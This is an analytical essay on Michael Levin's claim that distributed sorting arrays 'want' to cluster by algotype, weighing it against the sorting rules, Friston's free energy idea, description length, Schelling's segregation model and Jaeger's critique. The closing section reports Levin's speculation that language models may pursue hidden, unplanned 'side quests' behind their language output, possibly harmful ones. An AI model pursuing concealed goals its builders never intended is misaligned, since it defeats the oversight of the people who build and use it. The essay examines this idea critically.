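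## Does this show that simple machines have goals of their own?

Levin thinks it does, and his argument depends mostly on the grouping. He set it out at length in a November 2025 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. He starts from the principle that we have to find out by experiment how much agency a system has, and can't settle it by noting that the system is simple or isn't alive. The experimenter guesses what the system is aiming for, puts an obstacle in the way, and watches how resourcefully the system gets past it.

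Levin says the arrays sort because the programmers make them. But nobody asked for cells of the same algotype to gather together, or ruled it out, so he calls the grouping an "intrinsic motivation" and says "the clustering is what it wants to do".

Levin finally extends this argument to other machines. He argues that if a few lines of code can have a motive of their own, it would be strange if living things were the only more complex systems with anything similar. He said his laboratory had looked at about five other systems, which he admitted was a small sample.

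### A goal that nobody blocked

The second step is the weak one by Levin's own standard. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he warned that seeing a system do something does not prove that it is the system's goal, and that one has to try to stop the system from doing it. He said his team had done this with the sorting algorithms. They did it for sorting, by freezing cells, but Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that broke up the groups to see whether they would form again. Allowing repeated numbers was a different kind of test because it removed an obstacle to grouping. Levin compares it to letting a child out of maths class to find out what else the child likes.

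Even that test went partly against him, because the groups did not last in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells. If cells wanted to be near their own kind, the groups should have lasted in every mixture once repeated numbers allowed it. The cells' rules, unlike the supposed motive, explain this exception.

It is also unclear what the goal would be. Levin told Fridman that an array "will cluster as much as you let it". The paper describes the grouping as aiming for a specific value instead of a maximum, though its discussion section also mentions properties that such behaviours "actively seek to maximize".

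As the previous section showed, exchanging two equal numbers in a finished list can change the grouping, and nothing changes it back. A defender of Levin could reply that the fair time to interfere is halfway through the sort, while the groups exist. Some groups would re-form under the published rules. For example, if someone put a bubble cell between a waiting 7 and 3, it would have to move out again. This looks like a small goal by the paper's minimal definition.

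But if someone puts a 5 between a waiting 3 and 7, it stays there, even though it separates two cells of the same type. If cells preferred their own type, they would treat both pairs alike. The cells restore the order between neighbours, and cells of the same type come back together only where that order requires it.

The rules, the starting list and the order of turns together determine every swap, and therefore the grouping. Yet Levin also describes the grouping as lying between chance and necessity, neither prescribed nor forbidden by the algorithm.

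Levin suspects that such side effects could even provide "free compute", meaning useful work that takes no extra computation. By one measure, the grouping does seem to take no extra work, since mixtures of bubble and insertion cells need no more swaps than either kind alone. Its usefulness is less clear. When all the numbers are different, the grouping disappears by the end of the sort. When numbers repeat, someone might want each set of equal numbers arranged by algotype, but the arrays do only part of that job, and finishing it would take extra computation.

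### From "no magic" to a Platonic space

Levin accepts that a computer scientist could trace the grouping through the code step by step, and says that no miracle is involved. Zhang and colleagues also write that "there is no magic here". They claim that such behaviour follows from the rules and can make sense afterwards, but that predicting it often takes different concepts. They write that the cells act "as though" they had a strong affinity for each other, which is a weaker claim than saying that they have one.

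Levin is less cautious outside the paper. His blog post about it is titled "What do algorithms want?". On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he suggested to the neuroscientist Karl Friston that the grouping was a "hidden motivation", but called the idea far-out and asked whether it was silly. With Fridman, he spoke of wanting without such qualifications and connected it to a much larger theory.

That theory starts from mathematics. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, which helps them stay out of step with predators because both numbers are prime. They would still be prime however the physical world changed, so Levin concludes that non-physical facts shape physical events. He then proposes that minds are patterns of the same general kind as these facts, but more active, and that they enter the world through bodies that suit them. He calls these bodies "interfaces" and counts cells, robots,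 language models and simple machines among them. Seth Chaiken (2025), in *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces*, summarises this as extending to biology and cognitive science the idea that mathematicians discover mathematics rather than invent it. Levin provisionally calls the source of the patterns "Platonic space" but, unlike Plato, he suspects that the space itself may change.

Levin's main argument for an ordered space of patterns is that someone who assumes it exists can try to map it, whereas someone who believes only in the physical world can only record each surprising behaviour in a "big book of emergence". But the grouping can be worked out from the sorting rules without taking either approach, and the explanation ends in facts about order and counting. Many mathematicians would happily call those facts Platonic, but none of them is a mind, and the arrays don't support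 the step from truths about numbers to patterns with motives.

Levin says he will have been wrong if decades of work on which bodies produce which behaviours yield only a jumble. A clear pattern would be harder to interpret, because someone who believes only in the physical world could use it too. When Fridman asked whether the space was an actual place or just an effective model, Levin replied that science has only metaphors, and the question is how good they are. Given that answer, it is hard to see what the non-physical part of his view adds to an ordinary search for regularities.

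### Friston's energy and Goldstein's short descriptions

There are more technical ways to look for a hidden aim. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast discussion, Levin suggested to Friston that cells might settle beside their own type because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston's free energy principle describes anything that organises itself as if it were minimising surprise, roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. Friston applied this to the suggestion by treating each number as something that senses its neighbours' numbers and moves until they fit its expectations. In this account, a cell with the number 62 "expects" to be in 62nd place. He added that he had invented much of this on the spot.

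His first requirement was an energy function, a quantity that the sorting always lowers. He offered one off the cuff: square the differences between neighbours and add them up. This doesn't work. The list 3 2 1 scores 2, the same as the sorted list, and either of the two correct first swaps raises the score to 5. But measuring each cell's distance from its own place, which is closer to Friston's picture of the 62, does work. For a list of the numbers 1 to $n$, let

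$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (V_i - i)^2.$$

When a larger number $a$ swaps with a smaller number $b$ immediately to its right, $E$ falls by $2(a-b)$. So every swap by a bubble or insertion cell lowers it, and it reaches zero when the list is sorted. (The calculation is new here.)

So sorting fits Friston's scheme well, but the grouping doesn't obviously fit, because algotypes do not appear in $E$. Bubble and insertion cells lower the same quantity and differ only in when they can move. Friston himself raised the possibility that the two rules share one energy function but allow different sequences of moves, which agrees with the previous section's explanation of the grouping by waiting cells. Levin's version, in which cells prefer predictable neighbours, has trouble explaining the grouping. The most predictable neighbour is one that never starts a move, so a bubble cell ought to settle beside a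 waiting insertion cell rather than another bubble cell.

Goldstein suggested that the list as a whole might be minimising the length of its description. Once cells of the same algotype are together, an observer can write "five bubble, three selection" instead of listing each cell's algotype. Levin objected that the algotypes no longer matter once the list is sorted, so there might be nothing to compress. Goldstein answered that an observer can't know the list has finished moving.

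Zhang, Goldstein and Levin did not estimate how much sorting and grouping shorten the description of a list, but the estimate is easy to make. Recording the types of 100 cells takes about 100 bits when two equally common types are mixed at random. It takes about 97 bits at an aggregation value of 0.6 and about 86 at 0.72, the highest the paper reports. Recording a random order of 100 different numbers takes about 525 bits, and recording a sorted one takes almost none. Nearly all the shortening therefore comes from the sorting, which the programmers asked for, and only a small part comes from grouping. The description of the types also gets longer again when the groups break up, which would not happen if the list were trying to shorten it.

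The three men tested neither idea in the discussion. Friston proposed adding noise to the numbers, so that the list never settles, and watching what the groups do. He also wanted self-organisation to be "centre stage", and called purpose an optional way of describing it, useful in conversation, much as we say that planets attract each other. This is a friendly reading of the experiments, but if talk of purpose is optional, the grouping cannot show that the arrays have one, as Levin needs it to.

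### Are these still the same algorithms?

The sorting paper's critics have mostly been podcasters and forum users, and no scholarly reply seems to have appeared. Brett Hall (2026) discussed the sorting work in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of his podcast ToKCast, under a subtitle that begins "Bait and Switch". After listening to it, vladiim put the objection this way on Hacker News: once each number acts for itself, Levin is studying a group of interacting agents rather than the algorithms that students know. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce elaborate patterns in such groups. The standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours.

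This objection is fair about the grouping. An ordinary sort has only one procedure, so it has no neighbours of different types to group. That is why people could study bubble sort for sixty years without noticing such behaviour, a fact Levin emphasises. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin state the change openly, and they report that the ordinary versions also show what they call delayed gratification, so the objection does not apply to that result.

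The fact that the arrays are a familiar kind of system, a group of interacting agents, doesn't settle whether they have goals. An ant colony is also a group of interacting agents, and that is no reason to deny that it looks for food. Zhang and colleagues anticipate the comparison with cellular automata such as the Game of Life. They say they are interested in competent behaviour, such as getting around an obstacle, and not in complicated patterns.

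A closer comparison is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. Schelling placed two kinds of agents on a line or a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The agents usually ended up far more separated than any of them required. The arrays' grouping is more surprising in one respect, because the cells, unlike Schelling's agents, cannot detect each other's type. But Schelling's agents also had a preference, so a contented agent would move away if you surrounded it with the other kind. The array cells have nothing equivalent, as the 5 between the 3 and the 7 shows. Schelling's point was that strong segregation is poor evidence of strong preferences, and the arrays show that some grouping can arise with no preference at all.

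### Degrees of agency, and what is at stake for a list

Another objection is that all this is self-organisation, not intelligence. Cell membranes assemble themselves too, and few people would call them intelligent. Levin replies that this is not a yes-or-no question. In Footnotes2Plato's *Taming the Technological Dragon with Michael Levin* (2023), he said that words like these are "relationship protocols", guides to how we should deal with a system. We can change some systems only by rewiring them, while others respond to persuasion.

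This is a reasonable way to think about agency, and it makes the claim about arrays quite small. An array doesn't learn, so sorting once doesn't make it better at sorting again. The only way to change what it does is to change its code or its numbers, which puts it very near the bottom of Levin's own practical scale. Even if agency comes in degrees, the grouping may not add any. It could be a side effect, like the heat given off by a thermostat's casing, which isn't a second goal even though the thermostat has a goal in the minimal sense.

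Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at Vienna's Complexity Science Hub, rejects the single scale. His blog post "Why TAME is lame" is named after Levin's framework, the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) calls the post a "caustic critique" of Levin's work. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger argued that an organism has to work to stay in existence, so some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because its survival depends on it. A computer carries out instructions, and nothing is good or bad for it. He also said that the idea of intelligence as problem-solving dates only from around the Second World War, and that it leaves out judging which problems are worth solving.

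This is a strong argument against using the word "wants" for the arrays. An unsorted list is in no danger, and neither is a bubble cell surrounded by insertion cells. The argument is weaker against the paper, whose definition of a goal requires only a target state. Jaeger and Zhang's team could agree about every swap and still disagree about whether to call the result a goal. Jaeger also accepts that people might one day build a machine that maintains itself and has something at stake, though he sees no sign that this will happen soon.

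Levin responds to this division in his 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, arguing that our formal models leave out part of what both living things and computers can do. Jaeger agrees about living things, since a cell can always do something that the modeller did not include. But the arrays are a bad example for Levin's claim about computers. Apart from the timing of its threads, the program is the whole system, so nothing is missing from the model. Its programmers just hadn't worked out all its consequences.

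### What Levin concludes about AI

Zhang and colleagues say their work could affect fields including AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They warn against always choosing the lowest estimate of a system's agency. They write that overestimating agency wastes effort, while underestimating it leads to missed opportunities in engineering and medicine, and possibly to serious ethical failures.

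Overestimating a machine can also lead people to the wrong fix. To stop bubble and insertion cells from grouping, someone would have to change the waiting rule, and looking for a motive would waste their time.

Levin went further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, arguing that what language models say may be a "red herring", because we force them to produce language, and that the interesting behaviour could be "side quests" that nobody has thought to look for. His one example of what an unplanned motive might be like came from anthrobots, tiny moving structures that his laboratory grows from human cells. When the researchers put some on a scratched layer of neurons, the anthrobots healed the gap. Levin found this encouraging, but he called it a single observation and said the next twenty might show harmful behaviour.

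People who build a system should look for behaviour they did not ask for, and should test it by getting in its way. This practical advice is sound whether or not the arrays have desires. The arrays are weak evidence that language models have desires, because that inference assumes that the grouping was a motive. Levin says he does not know whether a language model's side quests would have anything to do with language. In the arrays, every swap that brings like cells together is also a sorting swap, so the side effect is inseparable from the task, and the way to understand the grouping was to study the sorting.
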